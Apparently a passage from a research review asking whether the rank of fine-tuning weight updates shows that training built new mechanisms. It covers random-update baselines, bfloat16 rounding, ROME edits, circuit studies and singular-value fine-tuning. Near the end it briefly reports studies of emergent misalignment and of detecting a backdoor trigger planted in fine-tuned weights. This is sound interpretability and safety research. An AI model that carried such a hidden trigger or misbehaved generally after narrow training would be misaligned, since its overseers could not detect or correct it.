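Other researchers have drawn conclusions from the rank of the whole weight matrix W. In *Timber*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared seven base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with versions post-trained to follow instructions and reason. The effective rank of W hardly changed. For one attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, it was 935 both before and after post-training.

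Earlier work argued that post-training is superficial, meaning it mostly draws out patterns the model learned in pretraining. Wu and colleagues offer the unchanged effective rank as new evidence for that hypothesis. They infer that post-training largely preserves the subspaces spanned by the singular vectors and mainly applies linear transformations among them.

That inference doesn't follow from the measurement, because the effective rank would be the same even if every singular vector had changed direction. The unchanged rank might still be informative if most updates of that size would have changed it, and applying a random update of the same size can test this.

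Altaf confirmed the measurement on two of the pairs, then added random matrices to the Qwen3-0.6B base model. Each had the same Frobenius norm as the real post-training update to that matrix. The table shows the effect on GSM8K accuracy and on the effective rank of W, both in percent:

| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5 | – |
| Base plus Gaussian update | 4.1 | 0.50 |
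| Base plus real singular values in random directions | 5.8 | 0.48 |
| Post-trained model | 64.5 | 0.13 |

The random update nearly destroyed the model's arithmetic but changed the effective rank by only half a percent. The small change in rank is less surprising given the size of the update. It was as large as the real update, which is 12.7% of the size of the weights, so it added only about 1.6% to their energy (the sum of their squared entries).

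The third row of the table is also evidence against using the rank of ΔW to tell meaningful training from meaningless training. The update in that row has random directions but the same singular values as the real update, so it has the same rank by every measure. The real update helps turn the base model into a working assistant, while the random one leaves the base model unable to do most of the arithmetic it could do before.

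The comparison is imperfect because the base and post-trained models used different prompts. With the base model's prompt, the base weights plus the real update scored only 19.9%. Many of the answers hit the length limit, but 42% of those that finished were correct, compared with 7–8% with random updates.

In all seven base and instruct pairs that Altaf measured, a random update changed the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times as much as the real one did, so post-training alters W in a structured way. But the effective rank can stay the same whether the change to the model is superficial, deep or seriously damaging, so none of this shows that post-training is deep.

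*Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why the effective rank is so stable. It reports that post-training multiplies the main singular values by nearly the same factor, and that factor cancels out when the effective rank formula converts the values into shares of the total.

In *GRRR*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026) found similar stability across 12 series of post-trained models, with a cosine similarity always above 0.9999 between the singular values before and after post-training. This figure also needs a noise baseline. Adding one large Gaussian matrix to another rescales the spectrum without changing its shape, so the similarity would be close to 1 whatever the magnitude of the added matrix.

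In a more informative experiment, they removed the part of each update that rescales the pretrained singular directions and kept the rest. In 24 of the 25 training stages that had clearly improved the model, the average mathematics score stayed within 4.3 points of the full model's. The exception was a small model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1, whose score fell by 20.3 points. In one of the 24 stages, removing the rescaling part lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing an equally large random part lowered it by 15.2. Most of the gains therefore came from changes that hardly affect the effective rank of W.

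### An edit based on effective rank

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method, Timber, rounds the effective rank of ΔW up to a whole number K, keeps the K strongest directions and shrinks the others, typically to 20% of their strength. The aim is to move the model slightly back towards its base version, so that it explores a wider range of solutions. They report that the average score on five benchmarks rose by 0.4 to 1.7 points for all seven models.

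Effective rank does not appear to mark the boundary between useful and useless directions. An update's effective rank is close to that of noise, so using it as the cutoff removes very little. For Qwen3-0.6B, Altaf found that this cutoff leaves 98.9% of the update's energy untouched. On all 1,319 GSM8K problems, the recommended edit changed average accuracy by 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 0.8. Shrinking the whole update evenly by about a quarter raised accuracy by 3.4 points.

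Even shrinking doesn't always help. Altaf found that it lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, though the interval included zero. Wu and colleagues found that it quickly hurt Llama-3.2-1B.

Wu and colleagues' largest reported gain for Qwen3-0.6B was also on GPQA-Diamond, from 23.7% to 28.8%. It came from their mildest setting, which shrinks the weak directions to 80% of their original size. Since those directions hold 1.1% of the energy, the edit changes the update by only about 2% of its size. Altaf tried the same setting and saw a change of 0.9 points, with an interval of about three points either way. The prompts and length limits differed, so this isn't an exact replication, but chance could plausibly explain Wu and colleagues' gain, which amounts to ten questions.

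Some of the weak directions contribute to the skill, however. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) models an update as a low-rank signal plus a residual that behaves like a random matrix. Under that model, measures that count directions would mostly count the residual. But when Altaf deleted everything beyond the stable rank, which removed 59% of the update's energy, accuracy on 300 GSM8K problems fell by 4.2 points. Ping and colleagues' compression results also suggest that some of these directions are useful.

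### Rounding errors that look like rank

Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, which can distort the rank of an update. For a weight near 0.01, the format loses any change smaller than about 0.00004. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) compares this with a typical reinforcement-learning step of about 0.000003. At that rate, the weight would need about 13 steps in the same direction before its stored value changed.

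Small updates are lost to rounding if the training program stores the weights only in bfloat16, but if it also keeps a 32-bit copy, they accumulate there until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 weights. *AuroraRL* (2026) reports that after one step of training Qwen3-8B, only 1.27% of the weights that had changed in 32-bit precision still differed after rounding to bfloat16. In Altaf's first experiments, which stored the weights in bfloat16 throughout, 77–98% of the weights never changed.

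Rounding can also raise the apparent rank, because it adds small errors to the stored weights and a matrix of such errors has nearly full rank. In the last two training stages of OLMo 2 1B, the threshold count is 91% for the DPO update and 92% for the reinforcement learning update. Altaf simulated the rounding errors and found that only 13% of the directions in the DPO update and 3% in the reinforcement learning update were stronger than rounding alone could produce. Rounding may also explain part of Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning produces nearly full-rank updates, since they count directions too.

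The simplest check is to count the weights that are identical in both checkpoints. For the two OLMo updates, 39% and 52% of the weights are identical. Zhu and colleagues count two bfloat16 weights as unchanged if they differ by at most 0.1% of the larger one, which in bfloat16 means they are identical. An absolute tolerance can mislead. For example, a tolerance of 0.00001 would count weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although they are about 134 representable steps apart.

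If many weights are unchanged, researchers can simulate the rounding error and ignore directions weaker than the error's largest singular value. In nine of the twelve pairs tested, at least 91% of the released update's directions were above this threshold. In their own experiments, researchers can avoid most of the rounding problem by keeping the weights in 32-bit precision, as Altaf did in the final runs.

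### What code and longer training change

The training data has some effect on rank. In SmolLM2, code gave a stable rank of 3.4%, compared with 2.5% for instructions and 2.0% for Wikipedia. Repeating the runs with new seeds and data samples changed these figures by at most 0.03 percentage points. This fits the idea that code requires more new directions, although Qwen showed no such difference with the same amount of text.

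Longer training on code also spread the update across more directions. The original code runs took about 700 steps because the files were long. When Altaf extended them to about 1,800 steps, using 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code, the stable rank rose from 9.4% to 11.4% in Qwen and from 3.4% to 4.2% in SmolLM2. Biderman and colleagues found the same trend in their code run using a different measure. In Qwen, the length of training affected the rank more than the choice between instructions, Wikipedia and code, so comparing ranks across studies is unreliable unless the amount of training matches.

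Released models show no consistent effect of training on code or mathematics. Altaf measured thirteen updates in models of up to 8 billion weights, and all had stable ranks 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the code update was more concentrated than the instruction update (19.4% against 28.0%). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the instruction update was the most concentrated, at 5.1%, against 19.1% for code and 20.0% for mathematics. These models also differ greatly in how long they trained.

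Other studies confirm that training data and methods affect the spectrum. *How Instruction and Reasoning Data shape Post-Training* found that reasoning data produces gradients of substantially higher effective rank than instruction data does. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the effective rank of an agent's updates depends on the kind of training, with a similar ordering in two models. Such differences may help identify how a model was trained, but they don't show that a higher-rank update created more new mechanisms.

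The directions of an update depend on the training data more clearly than its rank does. In SmolLM2, the leading directions of two runs overlapped by 0.34 to 0.51 when the runs used the same kind of text, and by 0.12 to 0.13 when they used different kinds. Random directions would overlap by 0.02.

All the controlled runs come from one researcher and two small models, and the preference experiment used only one of those models. The averages could also hide a local change. Suppose instruction tuning built a mechanism in two of Qwen's 168 matrices and doubled their stable rank. The model's average would rise from 9.7% to about 9.8%, no more than the difference between two runs on the same kind of data. Altaf also gives averages by matrix type and by quarter of the network, but a change in one or two matrices could still be too small to notice in them.

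No one established whether fine-tuning on instruction data, Wikipedia or code built a mechanism. Testing whether rank rises when training builds one would require models in which researchers have already used interventions to identify what training built.

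## Do spectral measures agree with direct tests of mechanisms?

Two small examples show that an update's rank and its effect on a mechanism can come apart in either direction. The first is the case, mentioned earlier, in which training multiplies every weight in a full-rank matrix W by 1.1:

$$\Delta W = 0.1\,W = \sum_i 0.1\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad W + \Delta W = \sum_i 1.1\,\sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

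The update has full rank, but it only reweights existing singular vectors and adds no new ones. If W is the query matrix of an attention head, the head's score for each position is multiplied by 1.1. The ratio of its attention to positions j and k changes from exp(sⱼ − sₖ) to exp(1.1(sⱼ − sₖ)), so the head still attends most to the same positions, but more sharply.

The second example is an edit that gives a model a fact it did not have. Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). The method treats one MLP matrix W as a memory, in which a key vector k represents a subject and Wk is the stored information about it. To change a fact, ROME takes the key k\* the model produces at the last token of the subject's name. It then uses gradient descent to find a value v\* that makes the model give the new answer when v\*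 replaces the matrix's output. In an example from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), the edit changes the answer from France to England.

The edit Δ has to satisfy (W + Δ)k\* = v\* while disturbing other keys as little as possible. If C is the average of kkᵀ over ordinary text, the average squared disturbance is tr(ΔCΔᵀ). Minimising it under the constraint, with a vector of multipliers λ, gives Δ = λk\*ᵀC⁻¹. Putting this back into the constraint fixes λ, and the edit is

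$$\Delta = \frac{(v^{*} - Wk^{*})\,k^{*\top}C^{-1}}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^{*}}$$

This is one column times one row, so its rank is one however large the matrix is and however surprising the fact.

The edited model looks up the new fact in the same way as its other facts, so by the definitions used here, ROME adds an entry to an existing mechanism. The same formula could also create a new mechanism. If k\* is the direction that the extraction component writes and v\* is the direction that the addition component reads, the edit is the rank-one link between the two components described earlier.

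As with the library functions, when one matrix receives many such edits, the rank of the combined update mostly reflects the number of facts changed. ROME stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the reverse statement, so changing both takes two edits. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses the rank-one form of the update to help identify the edited layer, but the editing method imposes that form, just as LoRA imposes the rank of its updates.

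The location of a successful edit is not reliable evidence about mechanisms either. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default. Its developers chose that layer by causal tracing, a form of patching used to locate where a model recalls a fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers that causal tracing identifies are often not the ones where editing works best.

### Mechanisms that span several matrices

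A rank-one update can also switch on a large circuit that the model already has. Suppose seventy attention heads do something useful only when the running vector has a large component along a direction g. Adding s·gkᵀ to a single earlier matrix adds g to the running vector whenever the matrix's input contains k, which can switch on all seventy heads without changing their weights.

Spectral measures miss this kind of relationship because they treat each matrix separately. Consider a matrix W₁ that writes to the running vector and a matrix W₂ that reads from it. After training, the path through both is

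$$(W_2 + \Delta_2)(W_1 + \Delta_1) = W_2W_1 + W_2\Delta_1 + \Delta_2W_1 + \Delta_2\Delta_1$$

Let Δ₁ = pkᵀ and Δ₂ = vpᵀ, where p is a spare unit direction that W₁ never writes to and W₂ ignores. The two middle terms are then zero, and the last term is vkᵀ, a new route from k to v. If q, another spare direction at right angles to p, replaces p in Δ₂, the last term is also zero and the pair does nothing. Both updates still have rank one and the same strength, so any rank measure gives both pairs the same score.

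### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

These examples show what is possible, but not what training usually does. For that we need models whose components researchers have tested directly.

Prakash and colleagues come closest to varying the rank while holding the data fixed. Their entity-tracking study, in which a model has to name the contents of a box, included two versions of Llama-7B fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA, and FLoat-7B had all its weights fine-tuned. They did not measure the spectrum of either update, but the two updates almost certainly differ greatly in rank, because LoRA caps the rank of Goat's update, while full updates to other language models have been nearly full-rank in the strict sense.

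The table gives accuracy when the researchers kept only certain attention heads and replaced the output of the others with its average. Guessing would score 0.14.

| Heads kept | Llama-7B | Goat-7B (LoRA) | FLoat-7B (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The 72 found in Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| The 175 found in Goat-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

The LoRA and fully fine-tuned models behave almost identically, and the circuit found separately in each recovers at least 93% of the other's accuracy. The two methods therefore seem to have improved the same mechanism in nearly the same way.

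The bottom row also shows that the 175 heads alone score 0.77 in the original Llama-7B, higher than the complete model's 0.66. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of the other heads work against the right answer. About two thirds of the improvement from fine-tuning was therefore available in the base model by silencing the other heads, which strengthens the case for reuse. However, the circuits overlap less than their phrase "approximately a superset" suggests, since only 54 of the 72 original heads have the same role in Goat's circuit.

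Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied fine-tuning on synthetic tasks. They built some of the models with Tracr, which turns a written program into transformer weights, so they knew what those models computed before fine-tuning. The workshop version, *How does fine-tuning affect your model?*, lists pruning (deleting units) and probing (training a small classifier to read information from activations) among its methods. They found that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying capabilities and usually added a minimal transformation on top, which they call a wrapper. A capability hidden by a wrapper came back after a few steps of further training on a related task.

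This is another finding of reuse, but it doesn't establish that a wrapper must be a low-rank update. Pruning and probing don't measure rank, and a functionally trivial change can have full rank, as in the 1.1W example.

### New connections at low rank

Models changed more in Wang and colleagues' study of arithmetic circuits. The researchers scored each connection between components by using gradients to estimate how the model's output would change if that connection carried its value from a corrupted version of the problem. This is faster than replacing each value but less direct. They kept the top-scoring 5% of connections as the circuit. Most of the connections that fine-tuning added to or removed from the circuit were in the middle layers.

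Connections changed more than components under all four training methods tested: full fine-tuning, LoRA, AdaLoRA (which adjusts the rank of each adapter during training) and IA3 (which only multiplies existing activations by trained scales).

IA3 is a useful control, although the study does not present it as one. It multiplies a layer's outputs by scales, which is the same as changing the weight matrix W to DW, where D is a diagonal matrix, so the update is (D − I)W. If W is square and has full rank, and every scale differs from 1, the update also has full rank. The LoRA updates in the study have rank 32 at most. Both methods still changed connections more than components, though IA3 changed fewer of each.

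IA3 can only rescale existing activations, so some of the connections counted as new must be old ones that became strong enough to enter the top 5%. A change in connections is therefore weaker evidence that fine-tuning built a new mechanism than Wang and colleagues' term "new circuits" implies, although rescaling many layers at once could in principle produce a new joint computation.

Most of the gains also needed very few directions. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the tasks, including a two-step task with problems such as (61 − 45) × 45:

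| Task | Before | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction up to 300 | 18.3 | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.5 | 79.2 |
| Number sequences | 15.7 | 67.1 | 79.6 | 92.7 | 91.5 |
| Least common multiple | 18.8 | 86.4 | 91.2 | 92.8 | 91.4 |
| Two-step arithmetic | 0.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 | 64.7 | – |

Across the five single-step tasks, rank-2 updates gave 68–93% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. If those improvements depended on new circuits, two directions per matrix were enough to build most of the circuitry needed.

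The two-step task is the best candidate for construction, because the base model could hardly do it. Some of the jump from 0.9% to 59.6% probably comes from the model learning to give only the final answer. But the circuit for the two-step task shares 69 of its 100 strongest connections with the combined circuits for the separate steps, while the addition and multiplication circuits share 51 with each other. We would expect this if the model had learned to chain two shorter computations, which would be construction from existing parts using an update of rank 2.

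Wang and colleagues also used the circuits to decide where to allow a higher rank. Their method, CircuitLoRA, finds the five layers whose connections changed most in an earlier fine-tuning run, then gives those layers adapters of rank 32 and the others rank 8. Over the five single-step tasks this averaged 92.6%. Giving the higher rank to five random layers averaged 88.6%, and rank 16 everywhere averaged 89.2%. (*IFCLoRA* (2026) allocates rank from a graph of interactions inside the model before any fine-tuning.)

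This suggests that extra rank helps most in the layers where the circuit changes, which would link rank to mechanism. But CircuitLoRA also used different learning rates in the chosen layers. On number sequences, those layers trained at twice the ordinary rate, and CircuitLoRA beat the random control by 10.5 points. On multiplication and division, they trained at a lower rate and the advantage was half a point, though accuracy was already above 95%. If the random control used the ordinary rate throughout, some of the benefit may come from the higher learning rate.

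### Reading rank-one adapters

At rank 1, a LoRA update has the form baᵀ. For an input x it adds a·x times the vector b, so a single number records how strongly the adapter acts at each position in the text. Higher ranks have no such natural reading. As *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) explains, any invertible r by r matrix M gives

$$BA = (BM^{-1})(MA)$$

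The same update can be decomposed into adapter directions in infinitely many ways. The SVD selects one of them, but the model may not use those directions as separate units. At rank 1, the decompositions differ only in the scale and sign of the directions.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On three reasoning benchmarks, the adapter recovered 73–90% of the gain from full fine-tuning. It adapts seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so although the update to each matrix has rank one, the model as a whole gained 448 directions that can work together.

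The researchers conclude that the adapter both elicits and exposes reasoning signals. "Elicits" suggests that the adapter reuses mechanisms already in the base model, and the small number of trained directions is consistent with that. But an interpretable activation only shows when a component is active. Testing whether the reasoning that follows was already in the base model requires an intervention.

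According to *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, the activations of rank-1 components are also only about as specific as those of ordinary MLP neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things. The paper reports that researchers had linked a turn in the vector b during training to the onset of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave more generally. Others then found the same turn when they trained on harmless data, so the turn does not by itself indicate misalignment.

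### Main directions in the activations

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, tried to interpret the main directions in which fine-tuning changes a model's activations. Chopra fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks: judging the logical relation between sentences, solving math problems, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The directions came from an SVD of the difference between the tuned and original models' activations on the same text, not from an SVD of ΔW.

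The leading direction held 68–89% of the variance in the activation change at layer 7 and 17–33% at layer 22. Altaf's full update to Qwen2.5-0.5B had only 4.2% of its energy in its strongest direction. The models and training data differ, but such a gap can also come from the inputs. An update ΔW changes a matrix's output by ΔWx, so the spread of the change depends on the inputs x as well as the update. If real inputs vary mostly along a few directions, a high-rank update can produce a concentrated change in activations.

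*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) makes the opposite point, that a rank-r update can change activations along many more than r directions. With the same inputs, the change at the output of a single adapted matrix is limited to r directions, because BAx is always a combination of the r columns of B. In later layers, nonlinear steps reshape that change and other adapters add their own, so the total can spread along more directions. The rank of a weight update is therefore a poor guide to how many features of the computation changed.

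Chopra interpreted the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. A language model then sorted the features that best matched the leading directions into seven categories. Across the four tasks and two layers, 41 of 91 matches were classified as unrelated to the task. Chopra describes this as the largest category in every case, but refusal training at layer 7 had five matches about reasoning and four unrelated ones.

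The result fits the idea that the largest directions of an update need not carry the skill, but it lacks a baseline. The dictionary has 262,144 features, many of which probably concern narrow topics, so a random direction might match unrelated features just as often. Dictionary size also matters. Chopra pushed activations along the main directions and recorded which features switched on or off. For tool calling at layer 22, 42.5% of these features were unrelated with the smallest dictionary and 12.0% with the largest. Chopra fed the altered activations only to the autoencoder, not back into the model, so the experiment doesn't test whether the directions affect the model's answers.

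Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified a trained-in trigger token from ΔW, but only by comparing it with clean fine-tunes, because the raw token rankings of even two clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78. The trigger still worked 97% of the time after all the scanned weights were restored to their original values, so the trace it left in those weights was not the mechanism.

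### Allowing only reweighting

Singular-value fine-tuning (SVF) turns the question of reuse into a training constraint. It freezes the singular vectors of each pretrained matrix and trains only their strengths:

$$W' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma')\,V^{\top}, \qquad \Delta W = U\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma' - \sigma)\,V^{\top}$$

Multiplying W by 1.1 is the simplest SVF update. An SVF update can have full rank, but it can only strengthen or weaken what each matrix already does. If SVF matches full fine-tuning, the task didn't require new directions in the adapted matrices. Failure is harder to interpret, because SVF trains less than 0.1% of the weights and because reusing a mechanism may require sending its output to a different component, which SVF can't do within a matrix.

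Turkoglu, Marsocci and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse or Relearn?*, compared SVF with rank-8 LoRA and full fine-tuning on image models. Some were Earth-observation models pretrained on satellite and similar data, and others were pretrained on ordinary images. They also trained the same Earth-observation architectures from random weights. This control is important because success with SVF would not be evidence of reuse if SVF worked equally well on random singular vectors. Their main analysis used five benchmarks where pretraining clearly helped.

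They then measured three properties of the full updates. The size of an update is its Frobenius norm divided by that of the pretrained matrix. Its effective rank is the entropy measure divided by the highest possible rank. The subspace overlap uses the same formula as Altaf's comparison of two updates, but applies it to the 32 leading directions of each matrix before and after training and averages the input and output sides. An overlap of 1 means that the leading subspaces are unchanged. The table gives the three measures for attention layers, followed by the average test scores in percent. The first row averages three models over four benchmarks:

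| Benchmark | Overlap | Effective rank | Size | Full | LoRA | SVF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.99 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 90.8 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| MADOS (marine pollution) | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 59.5 | 58.8 | 57.7 |
| PASTIS (crop maps) | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 37.6 | 36.4 | 34.8 |
| FLAIR-2 (aerial photographs) | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 36.4 | 37.5 | 34.4 |
| BraDD (deforestation by radar) | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 54.8 |
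| TimeMatch (crops over time) | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 83.9 | 79.7 | 65.9 |

On ordinary images, full fine-tuning barely moved the leading directions, and reweighting them alone (SVF) worked just as well. Averaged across MADOS, PASTIS and FLAIR-2, the scores were 42.3 for SVF, 44.2 for LoRA and 44.5 for full fine-tuning. On TimeMatch, where full fine-tuning changed the leading directions most, SVF was 18.0 points behind. The spectral measures therefore broadly agree with a test of reuse here.

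Spectral measures and direct tests disagree on BraDD. Full fine-tuning replaced nearly half of the leading subspace with an update of high effective rank, yet SVF scored higher without any new singular vectors, so the task did not require this reorganisation. The reverse happened with Tessera, the most accurate model on TimeMatch. Its attention layers preserved most of the leading directions, with an overlap of 0.72, but reweighting was not enough, since SVF scored 72.6% and full fine-tuning scored 87.9%.

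Turkoglu and colleagues therefore interpret the three measures together with accuracy. High overlap, a small update, low effective rank and a good score are consistent with reuse. High overlap with a poor score may only mean that the model has hardly learned. For example, a model pretrained on radar images kept most of its structure when they fine-tuned it on MADOS, but scored only 40.7, compared with 63.6 for its optical counterpart.

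They also checked whether update size alone explains the loss of overlap, and on TimeMatch it did not. Random updates of the same size left an average overlap of 0.67 in the attention layers, compared with 0.39 after training. But a low overlap doesn't rule out reweighting, because SVF can strengthen a weak old direction until it enters the top 32 and pushes another out.

The SVF scores may understate what reweighting can do. Most Earth-observation runs used a learning rate of 0.0001 for all three methods. The researchers raised the SVF rate tenfold for one model on PASTIS because the usual rate was too small, and they used 0.005 for some ordinary-image runs. LoRA's best rate for language models is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and SVF may well need a similar increase. Part of the 18-point gap on TimeMatch could therefore be due to undertraining.

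Comparing the models' internal features gives some support to the overlap measure. Across five models on MADOS, those with higher overlap also kept more similar features after fine-tuning (correlation 0.92). But five models is a small sample, and similar features don't establish that the same components produce the answer.

### Rank and mechanism in the same model

None of these studies both measured the spectrum of an unconstrained update and used interventions to find the components behind the behaviour in the same model. Prakash and colleagues found the components without computing the spectra, while Turkoglu and colleagues computed the spectra but tested only whether reweighting was enough. Shuttleworth and colleagues intervened on intruder dimensions but did not trace which components respond to them. Cai and colleagues' truncation tests show how many directions a skill needs, but not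 which circuit uses them.

The existing overlap comes mostly from training methods that fix or limit the rank in advance. In entity tracking, LoRA and full fine-tuning produced nearly interchangeable circuits. In arithmetic, connections changed more than components under LoRA, IA3 and full fine-tuning alike. In both cases the rank of the update could vary greatly while the circuit findings stayed much the same, which is evidence against inferring the kind of mechanism from the rank.

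This evidence covers only a few models and simple tasks, and in entity tracking, fine-tuning mostly reused mechanisms the base model already had. It therefore doesn't show whether full fine-tuning produces a higher-rank update when it builds a new mechanism. The two-step arithmetic result suggests that a new mechanism doesn't require a high-rank update, but Wang and colleagues did not show by intervention that the base model lacked the joint computation.
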